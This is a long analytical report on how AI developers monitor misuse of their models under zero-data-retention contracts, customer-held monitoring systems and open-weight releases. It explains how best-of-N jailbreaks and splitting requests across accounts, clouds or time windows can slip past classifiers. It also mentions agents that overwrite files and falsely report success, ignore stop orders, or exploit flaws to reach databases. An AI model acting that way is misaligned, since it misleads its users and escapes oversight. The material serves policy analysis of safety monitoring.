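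Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, and the attacker's conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. The victim's conversation would also have to be sampled. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the chance of that is 0.1%, however many conversations the attacker adds. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the clusters that Anthropic published in 2026, and failed. They came closest when they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

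Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider an attacker who adds conversations, and they seem right that it leaves this question open. As more outside researchers take part, more people will know a study's design in advance, and one of them, or an acquaintance, might have a reason to attempt such an attack. The danger to any one person in a random sample of Claude's traffic still looks small, but it would grow if Anthropic sampled more heavily or studied a narrow group of users.

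Some people want formal privacy guarantees instead of layers of precautions. Differential privacy, for example, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written descriptions. It would also make safety monitoring less effective, because hiding the influence of one conversation tends to hide the influence of ten as well.

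## Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026

Clio and Deployment Simulation both start from stored conversations, but customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts leave the developer almost none to study. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that it could not safely offer its most capable models on those terms and made 30 days of storage a condition of using them, though by September it was making exceptions.

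### What survives a zero-retention contract

Under a ZDR contract, the classifiers still run and the developer keeps its account records. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results. A classifier can block a request for malware, but nobody can later read what else the account asked for.

OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, even if the customer has ZDR. US law requires online services to report such material once they know about it. OpenAI says its staff otherwise cannot see ZDR customers' conversations, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

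Some features also require storage. Anthropic keeps any file that a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes it, regardless of the customer's contract. If the bookkeeper's accounting software used that feature, Anthropic could still have her invoices when it no longer had the conversation about them. When a customer asks for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic stores the description of that format for up to 24 hours but doesn't store the answers.

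Anthropic approves customers for zero data retention individually. The contract normally covers Anthropic's API and products that run on the customer's API key, such as Claude Code. It does not cover consumer plans, beta products or the Claude for Work chat app unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. Two employees of the same firm could therefore leave different records of the same question if one asked it in Claude Code and the other in the chat app.

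### What changed on June 9

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially for hacking and biology. Anthropic sells Fable widely and limits Mythos to approved partners.

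Consumers noticed no difference, since Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, including those that reached Claude through a cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described it as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, which is true only for the new models. Customers who did nothing kept ZDR on the older models but could not use Fable. Customers could also turn on storage in one workspace, a separate area of their account, and keep ZDR in the others.

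Who holds the text depends on which cloud the customer uses. AWS holds it on Bedrock, and Google holds it on Google's cloud. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic holds the text. Anthropic also runs Claude on Microsoft's cloud, so it probably holds the text there too. Microsoft's customers with zero data retention have to create a separate Azure subscription for the new models.

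Three days after the rule took effect, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the 30-day rule unchanged, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that checks each variation separately may block 299 of them and miss the 300th. The attempt would be easy to recognise if the classifier checked all 300 together.

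Credential theft is another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Suppose a hospital has used one API key for a year to summarise discharge letters, and a thief starts using it to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks. Under ZDR, Anthropic might notice that the key was being used more, and it would have any flags the classifiers had raised. But it could not compare the new requests with the old ones, and that comparison would make the theft obvious.

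This second reason matters more than it may seem, because ZDR never covered attackers who open ordinary accounts, and Anthropic approves the customers it does cover. The rule mainly adds information about companies that are unlikely to attack anyone, so its value depends largely on what it reveals about people who steal and use those companies' keys, or outsiders who use their products.

Anthropic's help pages on the rule do not name an attack that Anthropic caught because of the newly stored text. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June version of the policy, links to the 2025 espionage campaign and an earlier case of data extortion, but Anthropic had found both before the rule existed. Better evidence comes from the unauthorised platform for life scientists that Anthropic discovered in 2026. Some of the platform's traffic went through a ZDR service, so investigators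 could not read that traffic. The case shows that ZDR can hide misuse, though not how often it does.

### Twenty requests that look almost innocent

A simple calculation shows how much a developer can gain by linking requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that each request is of a kind twice as likely to occur in an attack as in honest work. An example might be a question about which ports a server has open. By Bayes' rule, each such request doubles the odds that the user is an attacker:

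odds after n requests = (1 / 99,999) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 50,000, so a developer that acted on this evidence would investigate about 50,000 honest users for each attacker. After twenty equally suspicious requests, the multiplier is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the odds are about 10.5 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 91%.

Suppose the attacker splits the twenty requests evenly across four accounts and the developer does not know that the accounts are linked. Each account has five requests, and 2⁵ is 32, so the odds for each are about 1 to 3,100. The developer would have no good reason to look at any of them. If it later found that all four accounts used the same payment card, it could combine the requests and get back to 91%.

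The same thing happens when an attacker divides the work between clouds. If ten requests go through Bedrock and ten through Anthropic's own API, AWS and Anthropic each have only enough evidence to put the probability at about 1%. Spreading the requests over time also works, because an attacker who sends one every three days never has more than about ten in a 30-day window.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that one suspicious request does not make the next more likely for an honest user. Real requests are rarely independent. A network engineer who asks about open ports will probably ask about firewalls next, because both are part of her job. If her twenty requests carry only as much information as five independent ones, the right odds are again about 1 to 3,100. A developer that doubled the odds twenty times would wrongly treat her as a probable criminal.

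The result also depends on how rare attackers are. If only one ZDR customer in a million is an attacker, which is plausible for companies that Anthropic has vetted, the same twenty requests give a probability of about 51%.

One objection to using this example as an argument for storing text is that Anthropic could do the whole calculation without the text if it stored a classifier score for every request. It already keeps classifier results under ZDR. Storing flags alone would not be enough, because a request that is only twice as likely in an attack would never trigger one.

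But a score covers only what the classifier was set up to check at the time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Each question might get a low score, and the two scores would not show whether both questions concern the same company, which is what matters. A developer that keeps the text can also search the past month of it after learning about a new kind of attack.

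So there is a good case for keeping more than flags, but it is less clear that the developer itself has to keep the full text. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems that leave the stored text, or the keys to it, with the customer.

The rule does much less to reveal misbehaviour by the model. By default, only automated systems examine the stored text, and they look for harmful content. If an agent overwrote the bookkeeper's invoices under the 30-day rule, Anthropic or the cloud company would have a record of it for a month, but probably nobody would read it. Under ZDR, Anthropic would depend on the accounting software's maker to keep a log and send a copy.

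### Why customers objected

Many businesses that use ZDR have promised others to keep information confidential. A law firm may have told a client that no outside company will hold its documents. If the firm sends a draft contract to Fable 5 and Anthropic stores it for 30 days, the firm has broken that promise even if nobody reads the draft. Hospitals and banks have their own legal duties, and JetStream Security warned users in medicine, finance and law about the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that companies had complained that the rule made the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

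Anthropic's promise not to train on the data does not solve this problem, because a developer can keep that promise and still hold the data, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes. A court can demand whatever data a company has. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it never had their data.

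Customers also had to trust Anthropic's judgement about which text to keep for longer. Approved reviewers can read flagged content, though Anthropic says this is rare. If harmful requests are as rare as in the earlier example with a million false alarms, nearly all the flagged text would come from innocent customers, and Anthropic could store it for up to two years instead of 30 days.

Anthropic has also changed the wording since June. It originally wrote that employees could read conversations only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's written request. On its current page, it omits "serious" and gives flagging as one example of when staff may look. It no longer mentions that reviewers' tools prevent them from copying or exporting the text, but it still promises to log every access in a record that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's review practices may not have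 changed, but customers can only hold it to what it has put in writing.

Some organisations chose not to use the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. The case is unusually clear because a leaked test question is worthless. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number.

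In September, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* in Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that large companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks. It traced the privacy concerns to Anthropic's June change. But much of the fear was that developers would train on the companies' intellectual property, which the rule does not allow. Some of the companies were also uneasy about the usage data that OpenAI and Anthropic collect from business customers, and a return to ZDR would not stop that collection.

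Other customers supported the rule. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic presumably chose which endorsements to publish, so we can't infer from them how common that view was. But a company's security chief has good reason to want misuse of its stolen API keys detected.

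In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and promised approved business customers zero data retention on its most capable models.

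### Two million prompts with bait in them

Customers who pay for zero data retention (ZDR) usually can't check that they are getting it. Dragos, a security company, found a way to test some of the providers' promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos researchers put bait in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and ZDR settings that had been ignored.

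The bait included web links and passwords that existed nowhere else, along with working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos logged every attempt to use them. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if someone tried one, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read, which companies had handled it and which privacy setting applied to it. The test ran from July to November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

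Many of the prompts went through routers, companies that accept requests and pass them to whichever provider runs the chosen model. A router may pass a request to another router, and every company along the way can read it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. McDaniel (2026) argues in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy flag binds only the first company in the chain. His employer sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts, but Dragos's findings support him on this point.

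In the largest breach, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and took a couple of hundred keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, ZDR could not have protected the requests, because they were stolen before anyone could store or delete them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests did carry a ZDR flag.

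A provider can suffer a breach of this kind without breaking its promise to store nothing, because ZDR cannot keep a prompt secret from an intruder who is already watching. Storage still makes a breach worse. An intruder who copies traffic for one hour gets only that hour's prompts, while one who breaks into a 30-day archive could get 720 hours' worth.

Dragos had stronger evidence against a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name. The lab's systems opened the links in more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". This alone doesn't prove that the lab stored the prompts, because an automatic security scan could open a link immediately without storing anything. But 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos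 had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have kept the rest. Dragos inferred that the lab had stored the whole prompt, although a stored list of links would also explain this.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, admitted to something similar on November 24. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR ones, stored them in logs and opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. MiniMax says it recorded only links and IP addresses and found no sign that prompts had reached outsiders.

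OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the router had dropped three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the withdrawals were precautions, so they don't all reflect broken promises. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method for regular use, and endpoints will have to pass a check to regain ZDR status.

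A bank cannot use these results to judge how far to trust a ZDR contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. Dragos did not name the breached providers, and a setting that passes through several routers is much weaker than a contract with the company that runs the model. The method also catches only people who use the bait, so a provider that secretly stored every prompt but never touched the links or keys would look the same as one that kept its promise. The study shows that some ZDR promises failed, but it does not measure what share of them did.

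### The terms in November 2026

Anthropic's list of Covered Models now has six entries: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the 5.1 versions added on August 31, and the 5.2 versions added on November 9. Thirty days of storage remains the default for all six, on every cloud. Anthropic can keep text for longer during a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

Since September, eligible customers have been able to use the Fable models with ZDR for a limited time, until they can move to Anthropic's customer-held alternative. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that this alternative had entered public beta on November 24. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse. While the exemption lasts, Anthropic is doing without stored text from these customers, although it called such text essential in August.

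The exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications. A bank could apply it to software for its employees, but the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting program would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer ZDR to its business customers. This restriction makes sense if Anthropic is mainly worried about strangers using other companies' products. It does not help with stolen keys, because a thief can steal a key from an exempt bank as easily as from any other customer.

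Customers who already had ZDR can keep it on earlier Claude models without an exemption. If they also want Fable 5.2 on the standard terms, they can use it in a separate workspace and send it only work they are willing to let Anthropic store for 30 days.

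## Monitoring data the developer does not hold: the OpenAI and Anthropic systems of late 2026

A bank that won't let Anthropic store its prompts may be willing to store them itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems for customers like this. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. The customer keeps the conversations, or at least the keys that decrypt them, and the developer's automated systems scan the conversations for attacks that no single request would reveal.

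This arrangement, called customer-held monitoring in this report, is for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that nothing changes for people on consumer ChatGPT plans, who never had zero data retention (ZDR).

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already runs classifiers under ZDR, and Private Safety Processing adds a check across related interactions. That check needs a history of those interactions. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers must keep this history in storage they set up and control, and must meet further technical and operational requirements described in a separate guide.

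In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own computers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. The developer documentation now lists a variant called Private Retention, which is probably this option.

OpenAI wants the system to find coordinated accounts, agents that ignore an order to stop, repeated attempts to get past safeguards, and threats disguised as routine research.

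When the software finds something, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the conversation. The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse still applies.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. In its August announcement, the company did not explain how much history the software examines or whose computers it runs on.

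### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic announced a system much closer to OpenAI's.

Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, many of whom had struggled to use models under its 30-day storage rule. Some would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts before another company could store their data. Many also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check flags, but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

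Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the record of prompts and responses goes to the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls it Sealed Safety Data. The customer decides who can open it, logs each access and can encrypt it with its own key. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

Anthropic's automated systems then examine a "rolling window" of traffic, in which new text replaces the oldest. The announcement does not give the window's length. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could delete everything after a day, the software would have little to compare, so Anthropic presumably sets a minimum.

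The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Pogorelec reports that it also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. For each suspected threat, the software creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can fetch the report from storage or through an API and feed it into the tools they already use to collect security alerts.

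Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption key and fully automated review, so two companies using EFS may have quite different protections. For example, one could hold its own key and still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged text.

Customers also lose some features. Under EFS with zero data retention, they cannot submit new jobs to Anthropic's service for processing large batches of requests, or have Anthropic run agents on Anthropic's computers. A customer that uses its own key cannot get answers in a guaranteed format from the newest models. Other features still work, but the arrangement doesn't cover them. If Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's containers, for example, Anthropic can keep the container's data for up to 30 days.

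The public beta began in November on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its own environment.

The table compares the two systems as the companies and Pogorelec describe them.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
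|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's under the customer's key | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Where the scanning software runs | Not in the announcement | The cloud company's environment on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude; not in the announcement for Anthropic's own platform |
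| What it looks for | Probing of safeguards, coordinated accounts, disguised threats, agents that ignore an order to stop | Cyber and biological misuse, stolen credentials, agents exceeding their users' intentions |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Not in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
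| Who can cut off access | OpenAI; the customer can also disable its own API keys | The customer can disable its own API keys; the announcement gives no procedure for Anthropic |

### How software reads text under someone else's key

An encryption key is a secret number used to turn readable text into seemingly random data and back. Companies often keep such keys in a cloud key service, which encrypts and decrypts on request without handing the key over. Anthropic already had a general feature that used such keys before EFS. The customer creates a key in its Amazon, Google or Microsoft key service, and the cloud company's audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with it. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains that, on Amazon's cloud, the person setting up the feature needs permission to write the key's access policy. The customer can stop Anthropic from decrypting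 any more data by changing that policy.

Software cannot compare a request from today with one from two weeks ago while the older one is still encrypted. The simplest solution would be for the scanning software to have the customer's key service decrypt the old record, then examine the text in memory and discard it. This is an inference, because neither company's announcement explains the step. The text is readable while it is in memory, so a customer's key protects much less against somebody who controls the scanning computer than against somebody who steals the stored files.

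The software could instead summarise each request when it arrives, since the model needs the readable text then anyway. It might record only the topic and the names of any computers the user asked about, and compare these notes later. That would expose less, but the software would still have to store something. Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's system, which cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information.

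Confidential computing is one way to protect text while software is using it. The processor encrypts a region of memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the computer's administrators shouldn't be able to read what is inside. The customer also needs to know which program is running there, so the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. The customer's key service compares this with the fingerprint of a version the customer has approved, and decrypts the records only if the two match. If an employee of the developer added a line that copied conversations elsewhere, the fingerprint would change and the records would stay encrypted.

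Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. His *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that these technologies can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a company's policies alone. The description of his talk does not say that Private Safety Processing uses them, and neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Pogorelec's account of EFS mentions them.

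Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties. Every new detection rule changes the program's fingerprint. If a bank takes two weeks to inspect each version, it goes without the new rule's protection for those two weeks. If the bank approves every version automatically, attestation shows only that it is running whatever the developer sent.

Limiting what the program can send out is a useful protection too. Suppose OpenAI's alerts have 20 categories and five levels of severity (both numbers are invented). There are then 100 possible alerts, and the most information that one can carry is

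log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

A typed character normally takes 8 bits, so even a faulty program could not leak much of a contract through the alert. The program could still leak text in other ways, such as through an error report.

### One alert, and a stolen key

Suppose an insurance company uses an API key to summarise claims. A thief steals the key and spends nine days using it to look for weaknesses in another company's network. The classifiers check each request and let it through.

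If the insurer uses Private Safety Processing, the text of those requests goes into the insurer's own storage. On the ninth day, OpenAI's software connects the requests. OpenAI receives something like "cyberattack, high severity", and the insurer receives the full alert. Its security team opens the stored conversations, sees that nobody in the claims department could have written them, and disables the key. Meanwhile, OpenAI has to decide, without reading the conversations, whether to suspend the account, which would also stop the insurer's legitimate work. The insurer can appeal afterwards and may choose to share the conversations.

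Under EFS, the software would create a Safety Case, and the insurer's team would investigate in much the same way. Anthropic's description of the process ends with flags going directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". It is unclear whether Anthropic gets a copy of the Safety Case or learns what the insurer found. Anthropic would still have the account records and the results of its ordinary classifiers. On Bedrock, where AWS runs the safeguards, Anthropic might learn nothing about the flag.

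Anthropic says EFS looks for stolen credentials. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, but OpenAI's software could probably detect the same pattern. Both designs seem well suited to this case, because the insurer is a victim too and knows better than any developer what its employees normally do.

The main weakness is the delay before someone reads an alert. If it arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has 63 more hours, enough for 22,680 requests at one every ten seconds. OpenAI could suspend the account over the weekend based on the severity rating, but Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent step. A thief who found the API key by breaking into the insurer's cloud account might also be able to delete the stored conversations and the alerts, a possibility neither announcement discusses.

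### An agent that exceeds its instructions

According to OpenAI's announcement and Pogorelec's account of EFS, both systems are meant to catch some misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by people. But their examples are fairly dramatic. The bookkeeper's agent, which overwrote three invoices and reported success, did not attack anything or ignore an order to stop. The stored data would include the evidence, since her instruction and the agent's file commands both passed through the model. Even so, the software probably wouldn't flag it, because it would have to look for ordinary failures to follow instructions as well as serious threats.

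If it did, the alert would go to the developer's customer, the company that makes the accounting program. The bookkeeper would find out only if that company told her.

The developer would learn little from the alert rate alone. Suppose the rate of alerts about disobedient agents rises from 10 to 30 per million sessions after a new model comes out. OpenAI would know that something had gone wrong and roughly how serious it was. But it could not tell whether the agents were deleting files or sending unwanted emails, or whether the new model had attracted customers with harder tasks. To fix the fault, engineers would have to ask customers for some of the conversations.

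Anthropic also bars using the stored data to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. That reassures customers, but it means a conversation showing how an agent went wrong can't automatically be used to train the next version. Only automated safety monitoring may read the data, which seems to rule out a Clio study of it too.

### When the customer is the offender

Sending alerts to the customer works well if one employee is misusing the model. Anthropic notes that large companies have long monitored their own staff for this kind of misuse, and an employer can interview the employee, check what they were supposed to be doing and dismiss them if necessary. Alerting the customer works badly if the company itself is the attacker, or if the person misusing the model runs its security team.

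Suppose a firm passes the developer's checks, gets access and starts writing malware. The classifiers may block its most obvious requests. If the scanning software detects the rest, it first warns the firm that its behaviour looks suspicious. OpenAI would also receive the category and severity, and could close the account. Anthropic can ban customers too, but its announcement does not explain how it would learn enough from an EFS alert to do so.

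The other consequences are inferences. A dishonest firm could tell OpenAI that it had investigated and found an authorised security test, and share the harmless half of its conversations as evidence. OpenAI would then have to choose between the customer's explanation and a two-part label, and might well give a paying customer the benefit of the doubt.

Because the firm controls the storage, it could also delete records before the software examined them, or withdraw permission to use the key. A careful developer would stop answering requests whenever its scanner lost access, but neither announcement promises this. To detect missing or altered records, the developer could compute a hash of each request when it arrives and keep that instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so an altered record would no longer match it. The name "Sealed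 Safety Data" suggests that Anthropic may do something similar, though a name is weak evidence.

Neither developer offers ZDR to everyone, so vetting should keep out many dishonest firms. When one gets through, these systems still give the developer more information about it than plain ZDR does, at least at OpenAI. They give the developer much less information than it would get if its own investigators could read 30 days of the firm's text.

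### An attack spread over several customers

Both companies say they want to connect activity across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. A bank may have hundreds of accounts for its own staff, and comparing those raises no new privacy problem. Comparing that bank's conversations with a rival's would be much harder to justify, even if only software read them.

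Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who split twenty mildly suspicious requests across four accounts, used keys stolen from four companies instead. No sensible system would raise an alert at any one company. The developer would have to combine the evidence from all four to see that an attack was likely.

The developer could do this without the text if each customer's scanner reported a running score. But OpenAI describes receiving a signal when the system identifies a risk, and here no single customer's score would be high enough to trigger one. Regular scores for every account would also reveal more about innocent customers than occasional alerts do. The developer would still need a reason to link the four accounts. They belong to real companies, so they would not share a payment card, but the thief might have used the same server to reach them all.

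An attacker who uses several clouds would be even harder to detect. If two of the stolen keys were for Bedrock and two for Google's managed version of Claude, no company would have all the evidence unless AWS and Google shared information. Pogorelec presents the operation against about fifty organisations as the kind of attack that EFS is meant to reveal. That seems right if the operators work through one customer's accounts, but less so if they divide the work among stolen keys on several clouds.

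### Who has to do the investigating

Gogia's main complaint about ZDR is that it moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. Suppose a company runs 40,000 agent sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. At an hour each, the 40 false alarms would take one analyst a full working week every month. A large bank could easily handle this, but the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting program might have five employees, none of whom has ever investigated a cyberattack.

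Anthropic replies that customers asked for this responsibility because their own teams have the training and clearance to read the material. This is convincing for the companies Anthropic names, such as Goldman Sachs, Visa and Comcast, but less so for small firms, which may buy the same models and have no staff who could be cleared for this work.

Customers have one advantage over the developer in investigating alerts. If an employee has asked 30 questions about breaking into a server, a colleague can ask her whether she was testing the company's own defences, whereas a developer's reviewer would have to guess. But each customer learns only from its own alerts. If a common accounting task keeps setting off the software, a hundred companies may each have to discover that it is harmless.

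The money matters less. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move the data. Ten billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 40 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Repeated scans would add to the bill, but most companies would probably spend more on staff.

### A label without the text

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible, since security companies have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep. He considers verification the hard part. OpenAI cannot check whether a "cyberattack, high severity" signal was correct, and a suspended customer may struggle to work out why.

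OpenAI's answer is that customers can investigate with their own records, appeal, and share text when they choose. This should correct some of the worst mistakes about individual customers, but it won't show how often OpenAI's software is wrong. If OpenAI sends 1,000 alerts and customers contest 50, the other 950 may include real attacks, false alarms that nobody reported, and alerts that nobody read.

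OpenAI could get a better estimate without seeing any conversations by choosing 100 alerts at random and asking the customers for a yes or no on whether each was justified. A dishonest customer would lie, but most false alarms presumably happen at honest companies. The survey would still miss the attacks that the software failed to detect, because those produce no alerts.

### Whether scanning counts as access

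*Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a post on the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, objects that customers can store their own data under EFS but "Anthropic still reads it". The Stack makes the milder point that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. A company that used to have plain ZDR may therefore end up storing a month of sensitive conversations that it would not otherwise have kept.

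The companies reply that only automated systems read the text. Anthropic's announcement quotes a customer, Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, who said the system gave the bank exactly what it had asked for: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reprinted his statement.

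Even under plain ZDR, the model reads every prompt to answer it and classifiers check prompts automatically, but the new systems leave the text exposed for longer. An intruder who takes over scanning software that has permission to decrypt stored records might get everything in the window. The customer might notice, because its key service would log a burst of unusual activity. But the log would only show that someone had used the key, and by then the intruder might have the text.

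Anthropic's documentation is also unclear about flagged conversations. Anthropic reserves the right, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. The same page describes EFS as a form of ZDR, so the clause could apply there too. That would be hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. Perhaps Anthropic wrote the clause for the older contracts and will exempt EFS, but a law firm would want written confirmation before sending Claude a client's documents.

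## Models that send nothing back: downloaded weights and classified networks

A developer still gets account records and classifier results from a customer with zero data retention. It gets neither when someone runs its model on machines that never contact the developer. This happens with open weights, which anyone can download, and with models on classified networks, which governments keep separate from the internet.

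### What Z.ai can find out about GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to Forkast, it has 744 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Users don't have to register, pay or report problems. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and the software that runs them often comes from someone other than Z.ai.

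Z.ai can still see how often people download the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, but the count doesn't show how much they use it. One engineer might download it once and copy it to 500 servers, and an automated test that fetches a fresh copy 20 times a day would add 7,300 downloads in a year. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the previous year. That is good evidence that many developers try Chinese models, but it doesn't show that those models account for 41% of use.

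Z.ai can also look for derivatives, which are models that other people have made by compressing GLM-5.2 or training it further. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Many may have no users, and companies often keep their most valuable derivatives private. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. Moonshot may have known earlier, but nobody could have found out by counting published derivatives.

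If a developer also runs its open model as a paid service, it can study that traffic in the same ways as OpenAI and Anthropic. But people often download a model because they don't want the developer to see their work. If hospitals run the model themselves and students use the paid service, the developer will learn a lot about how the model handles homework but very little about how it handles medical records.

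Finally, Z.ai can read what people publish about GLM-5.2. Researchers test it and companies describe their projects, but they tend to write about striking results. If the bookkeeper's firm had used a downloaded copy for the invoice job, its logs might show the agent's commands, but Z.ai would learn of the three overwritten files only if somebody told it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developer would then at least know who its largest users are, apart from those who ignore the licence.

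### Airbnb's 80,000 interactions a day

The House report gives unusually specific figures for private use of open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

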